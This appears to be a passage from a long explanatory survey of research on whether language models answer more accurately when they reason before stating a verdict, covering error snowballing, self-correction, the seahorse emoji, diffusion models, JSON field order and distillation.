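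Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models in the snowballing experiment rejected far more of their own false claims, but the researchers had asked about each claim specifically.

Written text can also override the answer a model would otherwise give. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), an incorrect chain of thought changed more than half of each model's answers on one set of questions, even though the models hardly needed a chain to answer them.

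### How often models retract their own mistakes

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models' own wrong answers. For example, when asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model answers "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately, such as where Clinton was born. They then had the model continue from its answer and counted how often it took the answer back.

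| Model | People with a given birthplace and profession | Celebrities with a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Some of this apparent commitment occurs only because the model stops writing after its answer. On the birthplace questions, Llama ended its sentence or its reply directly after the answer 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. But the same change made no difference on the celebrity questions, and Qwen rarely retracted its answers even though it almost never stopped after them.

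Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to tell right answers from wrong ones on other questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. Shifting the vectors toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including right ones, while the opposite shift reduced retractions to almost zero.

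The written answer was the same in each case, so the word alone does not determine what comes next. The researchers read and changed the vectors at the last token of the answer, when the answer was already in the text. The internal state could therefore be how the written answer affects the rest of the response, so the result does not clearly favour the idea that an earlier internal leaning causes both the answer and the explanation.

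Correcting the start of an answer does not reliably correct the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes edits to models' internal states that changed how the models began their answers to factual questions they had got wrong. One edit produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. These tokens began names and other facts rather than verdicts, but the result suggests that a correct opening is of limited use if the model cannot supply the rest.

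### The seahorse emoji

A model's explanation does not always support its verdict, as GPT-3.5's "[No]" answers about primes and GPT-4's occasional corrections showed. In 2025, many people noticed a stranger pattern when they asked chatbots whether a seahorse emoji exists.

There has never been a seahorse emoji. The Unicode Consortium, which approves new emoji, rejected a proposal for one in 2018. But when asked about it, several chatbots answered that it existed, produced a different emoji such as a fish or a horse, then corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes many times. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes a reply from ChatGPT that alternated between yes and no. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

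Theia Vogel published an analysis of this behaviour in 2025, which Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, summarises. Vogel used a method called the logit lens, which converts the vectors in the middle of the network into tokens as if they had already reached the final layer. It suggests the following steps:

1. In the later layers, the network builds a vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". This works for animals that have an emoji.
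2. The output step has to choose from a fixed set of tokens. None of them matches the vector, so it picks the closest one, perhaps a tropical fish.
3. The fish is now part of the text. Later passes process it as a fish, and the model writes that this is the wrong emoji.
4. The model tries again, and the same thing happens.

The model can therefore detect the mismatch only after it has written the emoji.

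duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations that Vogel suggested for the initial "Yes". Many people mistakenly remember a seahorse emoji, so the claim may be common in training data. Or models may assume that it exists because so many other sea animals have one. Neither explanation involves a calculation that is too long for one forward pass.

These responses show that models can contradict their own text immediately when the mistake is obvious. But they usually retracted the emoji and not the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so they kept trying to produce it. The opening "Yes" might have caused the repeated attempts, or the false belief behind it might have caused both the "Yes" and the attempts. Testing this would require replacing the "Yes" with "No" and checking whether the model still tried to produce the emoji.

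### Why models tend to stay consistent

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models rarely withdraw an answer because they see few examples of this in training. Tsui tested this idea by counting words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "No" in instruction-tuning data. In five common datasets without long chains of thought, the median example contained none of these words, even though most of them have uses besides correcting a mistake. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example.

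Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model became better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' proposal to train models on mistakes and their corrections, although the examples may also have taught the model to reason more carefully in general.

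A comment on the seahorse responses, quoted in Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, makes the opposite claim, that statements followed by corrections are very common in training data. Both claims could be true. A model might learn how to correct itself from ordinary web text, which includes arguments and forum posts where people do this, but learn not to do it from instruction tuning, which mostly uses polished answers.

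Another explanation is that a coherent continuation is the most probable one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text, which a wrong answer in the prompt can strengthen. This would explain why adding "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training, since a correction is the natural way to continue after "Wait". However, all the planted answers were wrong, so the figure does not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

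Association alone cannot explain why an answer's influence on a model depends on whose answer it is. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, an answer stopped influencing the model when the prompt attributed it to another model. Tsui's models corrected errors in a user's message that they left alone in their own replies. The models seem to have learned to treat text in their own replies differently. But a model also begins a new reply after an error in the user's message, while an error in its own reply may come at a point where it would normally stop. Tsui notes that the second experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose text contains the error.

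### Newer models

Models that reason before answering recover from planted errors much more often. The table shows how often four models reached the right answer after an error in their own output, averaged over Tsui's three sets of problems. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are separate models.

| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, after adding "Wait" | With reasoning |
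|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

A model that can correct itself well may still fail to correct a wrong answer when its reasoning is turned off. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4% in the same kind of test, compared with 52.5% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 results for GPT-4, which came from different questions and did not involve planted errors. Researchers can't easily repeat the test on most commercial models, because the companies don't let users write the beginning of a model's reply.

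Further reasoning does not always correct a model's early mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) traces each failure of recent models on interactive visual puzzles to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that they could no longer solve the puzzle. The analysis appears to start from failures, so it may leave out cases where a model corrected itself in time. In one puzzle, a model had to predict where a falling block would land. It worked out the right position and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted the position it had chosen at the start.

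## The effect of answer order on accuracy

A wrong verdict can influence the explanation that follows it. To test whether the model would have got the verdict right if it had reasoned first, researchers have models answer the same questions in both orders and compare the accuracy.

A model that states its answer before its reasons should be about as accurate as one that gives only the answer, since the reasons come too late to affect the answer. Accuracy can still differ a little, because asking for reasons changes the prompt.

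### Moving the chain of thought behind the answer

The best-known comparison is in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made chain-of-thought prompting popular. Both versions of the prompt put eight examples before each question. The standard examples contained only questions and answers, while the chain-of-thought examples included a short written solution before each answer, which led the models to write a solution before answering too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding the solutions raised accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3% for Google's LaMDA and from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's larger model, PaLM.

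The researchers then put the worked solutions after the answers. Accuracy was about the same as with the standard prompt, even though the models saw the same solutions as before. The model therefore has to write its own reasoning before it answers to use it in the answer. Reminding the model of relevant knowledge is not the main way worked solutions help.

In a control called "variable compute only", the models wrote a row of dots before the answer, with one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem. This also gave about the same accuracy as the standard prompt, so the benefit does not come simply from writing more tokens first. But an equation is much shorter than a written solution, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman later found that models need special training to use the dots.

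In a third variation, the models wrote only the equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where finding the equation is often the hard part. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With a full chain of thought, it calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

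### Problems with several steps

Putting the reasoning after the answer was no better than leaving it out, so the researchers' other comparisons between standard and chain-of-thought prompts also give a rough idea of how much order matters. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on four sets of word problems from the same collection.

| Type of problem | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Change in the number of errors |
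|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 94.1% | 94.1% | None |
| Addition and subtraction | 93.9% | 91.9% | 33% more |
| One equation | 86.5% | 92.3% | 43% fewer |
| Several operations | 42.2% | 94.7% | 91% fewer |

The problems with several operations had the largest gain in accuracy and also the largest share of errors removed, so low starting accuracy, which leaves more room to improve, can't fully explain the gain.

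Results were less consistent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require a model to combine facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. A chain of thought raised PaLM's accuracy from 68.6% to 77.8%, but GPT-3's fell from 65.9% to 65.4%. These questions resemble the senator questions in the snowballing experiment, where reasoning before answering removed all of GPT-4's errors.

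Wei and colleagues also found that a chain of thought helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A PaLM model with 8 billion parameters solved 4.9% of GSM8K problems with the standard prompt and 4.1% with a chain of thought. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, a chain of thought lowered LaMDA's accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6% and raised PaLM's from 25.2% to 35.8%. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a chain of thought improved accuracy more on AQuA than on the other seven tasks.

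Small models have since become much better at reasoning in writing, and answer order can now greatly affect their accuracy. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems that each hide three or four numbers in a long passage. The model has to find the numbers, in sentences such as "the secret key X is 42", and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. It got 91.8% of the problems right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

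These problems are not serial, because the formulas stay the same length however long the passage is. As with the flight questions, the model probably never learned to do the whole task in a single pass.

### Multiple-choice questions in both orders

In 2024, many chatbots answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) shows that Claude got this question right when asked normally but wrong when told to answer before giving its reasoning. Xie then tested four models on multiple-choice questions, with a sentence added to each prompt asking for either the answer or the reasoning first.

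The differences were much smaller than in arithmetic. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, reasoning first improved accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 5.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Claude, Llama and GPT-4o-mini did 0.8 to 3.4 points better when they answered first, while Gemini did 1.6 points worse. Those three models also did better answering first on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, though Claude gained only 0.1 points.

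Two of Xie's examples show how each order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude first answered that it has not, then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won one in 1986 but argued that this did not count as a win for the country. When it reasoned first, it started from Soyinka's prize and answered correctly. This is a wrong verdict that the model defended without inventing any facts. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly answered first that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore and lost sight of the trick in the question. (The figures print the two prompts under each other's headings, but the responses are in the order described here.)

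The two orders often led to different answers even when accuracy barely changed. Gemini chose different options on 34% of the LogiQA questions, although its accuracy differed by only 1.8 points. Changing the order must therefore have corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong, unless much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. Checking this would require asking each question twice in the same order.

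Xie proposes testing a model's reliability by checking whether its answers agree between the two orders, and reports correlations between agreement and accuracy from 0.51 to 0.999. However, each correlation is based on only four models, and at least one doesn't match the paper's own data. Xie reports 0.999 for answer-first accuracy on TruthfulQA, but the correlation calculated from the paper's accuracy and agreement figures is about 0.84. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes in both orders.

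Xie also showed each model both of its responses and asked for a final decision. On questions where the two responses gave different answers, the final answer was right 39% to 62% of the time. This was better than either order alone in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, equal to the better order in three, and worse in two. The method requires three responses to each question instead of one.

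### The car wash question

Chatbots have also struggled when someone wants to get their car washed 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested a template that has the model describe the situation, task, action and result. With the template in a ten-line prompt and thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the same template in a prompt of more than 60 lines from a commercial interview-coaching app. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

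Jo attributes the failures to instructions that made the model state its conclusion first. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the template, inferred that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by correctly recommending driving.

The main trials are weaker evidence for this explanation than that response, which came from a separate test with different settings. In the 20 trials with the first profile, no response mentioned that the car had to be there, so reasoning that came too late can't be the whole problem. The instruction that Jo considers most important, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", doesn't require the model to put the conclusion first. Under the longer prompt, the model also had to play a job candidate and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, which leaves little room for reasoning before or after the answer. A fairer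 test would keep the long prompt and change only the position of the answer.

### Judging documents

Companies also use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a comment breaks a website's rules. For this kind of work, some evidence favours answering first.

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages that supported each label. They tested 300 examples from each of five datasets, with the label either before or after the quotations.

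| Task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotations first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Checking scientific claims | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Finding personal attacks | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Comparing medical treatments | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Checking health claims | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

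GPT-4 did better with the label first in four of the five tasks, and the difference between the two orders was significant for reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims. None of Gemini's differences were significant.

The result does not contradict the findings on arithmetic, because quoting copies text that is already in the prompt and gives the final pass no new intermediate result, as a step in a calculation would. Quoting could even reduce accuracy, because a model that quotes an irrelevant passage may treat it as evidence. When GPT-4 mislabelled a scientific claim after quoting, its quotations usually had little in common with the passages that human annotators had chosen. But a misreading of the document could also cause both the poor quotation and the wrong label.

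The comparison on the two medical datasets is less reliable. When asked to quote before labelling, GPT-4 produced no valid quotation in 40% of the treatment examples and 15% of the health examples. The published counts show that the quotations-first accuracy figures leave these examples out, so the two orders may have been scored on different sets of questions. This hardly affects the other three datasets, where GPT-4 almost always quoted correctly.

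### Pictures, videos and driving

Two studies from September 2026 tested models that work with images. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same instructions in both conditions, changing only whether the answer came before or after a short explanation.

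The effect depended on the model. In one task, models had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On contradictions, Qwen's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA did better when it answered first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4. After further training of both models on examples in both orders, answering first was slightly better for all three kinds of sentence, by 1.0 to 5.0 points.

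They also used a benchmark called Winoground, where a model has to choose which of two pictures matches a caption. Qwen's results seem to show enormous effects of order:

| Correct picture | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| The second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Mean | 63.5% | 62.5% |

But Qwen was almost as accurate in one order as in the other. Answering first had mostly switched its preference from the first picture to the second. If the researchers had used only questions where the first picture was correct, as the snowballing experiment used only primes, answering first would have seemed to reduce accuracy severely.

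Formatting errors can also distort these comparisons. Qwen was more likely to break the required format when it explained first, for instance by replying that none of the options was right or by writing its own caption instead of choosing one. A program that looks for an option letter may not find one, so part of a measured loss in accuracy may come from the format. Further training removed most of these errors.

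In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that make driving decisions from camera images, such as which way to turn to leave a car park. A model trained to decide first had an F1 score of 74.50, compared with 72.14 for one trained to reason first. Because the two models were trained differently, the order at the time of the decision may not be the only cause of the difference. A fairer comparison comes from a single model trained on an equal mix of both orders, which scored 74.04 when it decided first and 71.71 when it reasoned first.

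Reasoning before answering raised the score of the weakest version of a driving model from 63.73 to 68.89, but lowered the score of the strongest version from 73.49 to 72.14. When researchers reversed the directions in the strongest version's reasoning, its score fell to 16.80, although the camera images were unchanged. A mistake in the written reasoning can therefore override the information in the images. Training on more concise examples that linked the camera images to the decision raised the reasoning-first score to 73.85, so some of the harm came from poor reasoning rather than the order itself.

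Lin and colleagues also tested two general video models on questions from three benchmarks, without further training, and changed only the order of the output. Both models scored higher on all three benchmarks when they answered first, by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

### When weak direct answering predicts a gain

If most mistakes happen because the model answers too early, reasoning first should help most where answer-first accuracy is lowest. The table lists some of the comparisons that changed only the order of the answer and the reasoning, sorted from lowest to highest answer-first accuracy.

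| Task | Model | Answer first | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding numbers and calculating | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 91.8 | +62.4 |
| Spatial questions about videos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.3 | 32.4 | −2.9 |
| Contradictions between picture and text (F1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.1 | 79.2 | +27.1 |
| General questions about videos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.9 | −3.6 |
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o-mini | 63.6 | 61.3 | −2.3 |
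| Contradictions between picture and text (F1) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.6 | 62.4 | −13.2 |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 82.1 | +5.7 |
| Personal attacks | GPT-4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | −4.7 |
| Scientific claims | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 83.3 | −3.7 |

The largest gain is at the top, but a low answer-first score alone doesn't predict a large gain. A model may do badly on questions about a video because it has misread the images, and writing a paragraph first doesn't help it read them better. Reasoning first helps when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can work out in writing but not in one pass. The small PaLM model couldn't do either on GSM8K, so order made little difference to its accuracy.

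The size of the gap will also change as models improve, because newer models can do more in a single pass, as Greenblatt's tests of direct answering showed. A problem that needed written steps in 2022 may not need them now. Most of the models in the table are small or several years old, so the figures are not estimates for the best models of late 2026.

### Models that can fill in the answer later

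Masked diffusion language models can fill in a response in any order, so they are useful for testing the effect of order. Such a model starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and leaves the rest blank. So even when the answer comes first in the text, the model can fill in the reasoning before the answer.

Yu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, on their problems with hidden numbers. They also made LLaDA fill its blanks in other orders.

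| Model | Reasoning at the top | Answer at the top | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident blanks first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |

LLaDA lost much less accuracy than Qwen when the answer had to appear at the top. In its usual mode, it filled in the answer to a simple addition after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to the hardest formula after about 203. Its confidence was lower for harder answers, so it filled them in later. It still solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

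LLaDA's ability to postpone its answer explains only part of the difference between the two models. When LLaDA had to fill its blanks from left to right, it wrote the answer early, as Qwen does, but its accuracy fell by only 26%. One possible reason is that LLaDA processes all the blanks at every step, which allows extra parallel computation, as filler tokens do. Its accuracy also had less room to fall, because it was much lower than Qwen's when the reasoning came first.

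Another diffusion model, Dream, lost 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when the answer had to come first. Its developers built it from an ordinary language model, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it inherited some of that model's dependence on order.

The same flexibility can also cause a model to settle on its answer too early. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when diffusion models fixed each token for good. Although the answer came last on the page, LLaDA fixed it before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses on MATH-500. It typically fixed the answer after 23% of the steps and the middle token of the reasoning after 50%. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of responses with an early answer from 15.9% to 24.5%.

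The researchers then allowed LLaDA to fill only blanks near the first remaining one, so that it had to work roughly from left to right. With the step-by-step instruction, this restriction raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 74.3% to 83.2%. Without that instruction, it corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer had come before the reasoning and 16.4% of the other errors.

Some of the benefit comes from using space better. A diffusion model has a fixed number of blanks to fill, and if it settles the answer early, it may fill the rest with text that can no longer change the answer. On MATH-500, the restriction improved LLaDA's accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 blanks but by only 0.4 points with 1,024.

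To isolate the effect of the answer's timing, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one blank for the option letter. They kept the model from filling that blank until about halfway through the process. For comparison, they blocked a single reasoning token for the same period, choosing one that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the option letter.

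| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token. Because the model, prompt and layout stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that committing to an answer too early can lower accuracy. But the reserved blank encouraged the models to answer much earlier than they do in ordinary responses. Dream, which gained the most, usually settled its answer after nearly all of the reasoning when it wrote freely on MATH-500.

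## Formats and training that put the answer first

GPT-4 and ChatGPT began almost every reply to the snowballing questions with "Yes" or "No", as people tend to do in conversation. Whether a model answers first also depends on its training, the format the user asks for, and whether it writes out reasoning before its reply.

### How instruction tuning changes the first token

The effect of training is easiest to see by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its instruction-tuned version. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, using factual questions with short answers. Given the same prompt, the tuned models began their answer with the first token, while the base models wrote filler first. Instruction tuning therefore seems to move the answer to the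 front, at least in these two families.

Tuning also changes what happens inside the network. The researchers trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.61 to 0.87 on tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 on the Llama base models.

The main subject of the paper is how a model's probabilities are spread at the moment it answers. One answer can begin with several different tokens, so the researchers add up the probabilities of all of them:

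P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | question, text so far), summed over every token v in S_c

Here c is an answer and S_c is the set of tokens that can begin one of its accepted wordings. In one example, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model assigned a probability of 0.24 to "Saint", 0.13 to "C" and 0.12 to "St", and the accepted wordings together had about 0.50. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.31, so greedy decoding picked it.

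The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 when the model began to answer. The table shows the results for some of the tuned models, each tested on 3,000 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
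| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

(Both percentages are shares of all wrong answers.)

The third column is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that larger models fail "despite knowing the answer". In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the correct answer and the model went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" could come entirely from "Adam Levine", so it doesn't show that the model was close to naming Adam Smith.

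The values in the last column avoid this problem and also tend to rise with model size. In these cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models it stayed around 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models commit more sharply as they get larger, whether the answer is right or wrong. The comparison with base models is less clear because a base model's first token may be filler rather than the start of an answer.

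The St Basil's example is also unusual because the different wordings of the correct answer were together more probable than the wrong answer. In the largest tuned models, the wrong token was on average about 1.5 times as probable as all the wordings of the correct answer combined.

These questions test recall and need no calculation, so the study can't show whether a model answers before it has computed enough. But it suggests why raising the temperature hardly changed GPT-4's error rate in the snowballing experiment. If tuning concentrates most of the probability on one first token, sampling at a higher temperature will usually still pick that token.

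### When the output format fixes the order

Programs that use language models often need answers in a form that other software can read. The most common choice is JSON, a text format made of named fields. A developer can describe the fields in a schema and might ask for this:

```
{"answer": "...", "reasoning": "..."}
```

If an object's answer field comes before its reasoning field, the model has to fill in the answer before it writes the reasoning, because it writes the object from left to right. Unless it reasoned before starting the object, it is answering directly, even if the prompt tells it to think step by step.

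Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found this problem while testing how output formats affect accuracy. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of several words, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". They compared free text, JSON requested by describing the format in the prompt, and JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON output. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in 100% of its responses to the last-letter task.

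| Model and task | Free text | JSON described in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, last letters | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |

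JSON itself can't be the whole problem, since Gemini did better on the last-letter task with JSON than with free text when the prompt described the format. The task is also a poor example of a serial problem, because the letters don't depend on each other and a network could find them all in parallel. The difficulty is more likely that models receive names as tokens rather than letters and have had little training in recalling the spelling of several names at once.

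JSON mode did no such harm on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. On a medical diagnosis task, Gemini scored 84.9% in JSON mode and less than 45% in free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers helped.

### The rebuttal and later tests

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argued that the study had compared good prompts with bad ones. Kurt works at .txt, a company that specialises in structured output, and so has an interest in the result, but the criticism is specific. A JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model to use "the tool" without naming the tool or the fields, or mentioning JSON.

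Kurt reran three tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with a prompt that showed the exact format, including a worked example with the reasoning field first. When software forced the model to follow the format, accuracy on the last-letters task was 77%, compared with 73% with the same prompt but no enforcement. On GSM8K, accuracy was 78% with enforcement and 77% without it.

This shows that JSON doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of field order, because Kurt also rewrote the instructions, added an example and restricted the answer to four capital letters. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a test of software for structured output, later used the same prompt and fields for its GSM8K questions.

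Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, had GPT-4o answer a small set of reasoning questions three times with each of two schemas that differed only in the order of their two fields. It got 46.67% right with the reasoning first and 33.33% with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlap, but the difference was significant in a test that compared the two schemas question by question (p < 0.01). The sample question ends with an instruction to think step by step, which can't help the answer if the schema puts the answer first.

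Putting the reasoning first does not remove every drawback. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a long JSON schema that asked for the known values, an approach and a checked solution as well as the final answer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The prose prompt asked for the same information without a fixed format.

| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
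|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times as much space. Fan argues that weaker models struggle to solve a problem and follow a strict format at the same time. But Haiku was nearly as accurate as Sonnet with the short prompt, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which models have enough capacity left to follow a strict format.

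GPT-4o-mini did worst when the software forced it to reply with a function call, a structured request to another program. It wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text. When the call was optional, it made one in only 8 of 100 responses, and its accuracy was 57%.

The simplest remedy is to let the model finish its reasoning in ordinary text and write the JSON afterwards. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) automate the switch by letting the model write freely until it produces certain trigger tokens, and then the software enforces the format.

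### Learning to answer first from reasons that come later

Reasons written after the answer come too late to affect it, but they can still help during training. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a short explanation (a rationale) for each correct answer in three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. One question was whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster.

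The researchers trained student models on answers alone, on rationales followed by answers, and on answers followed by rationales. They also repeated the last two with each rationale's words shuffled. The table shows each student's average accuracy over the three sets.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
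| Answer, then rationale | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 36.4% | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 70.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% |

Students that answered first did best, and they could stop as soon as they had written the answer. The rationale must therefore have improved the weights that produce the answer in a single pass. The usual training objective shows how this is possible. For an answer followed by a rationale with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, training tries to reduce this quantity:

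loss = −log P(answer | question) − Σ log P(rᵢ | question, answer, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The second part rewards the network for predicting words such as "strength" and "faster". To predict them, the network has to extract relevant information from the question, and it produces the answer with the same weights and many of the same internal vectors. When the student is later tested, the rationale is no longer used, but the changes to the weights remain.

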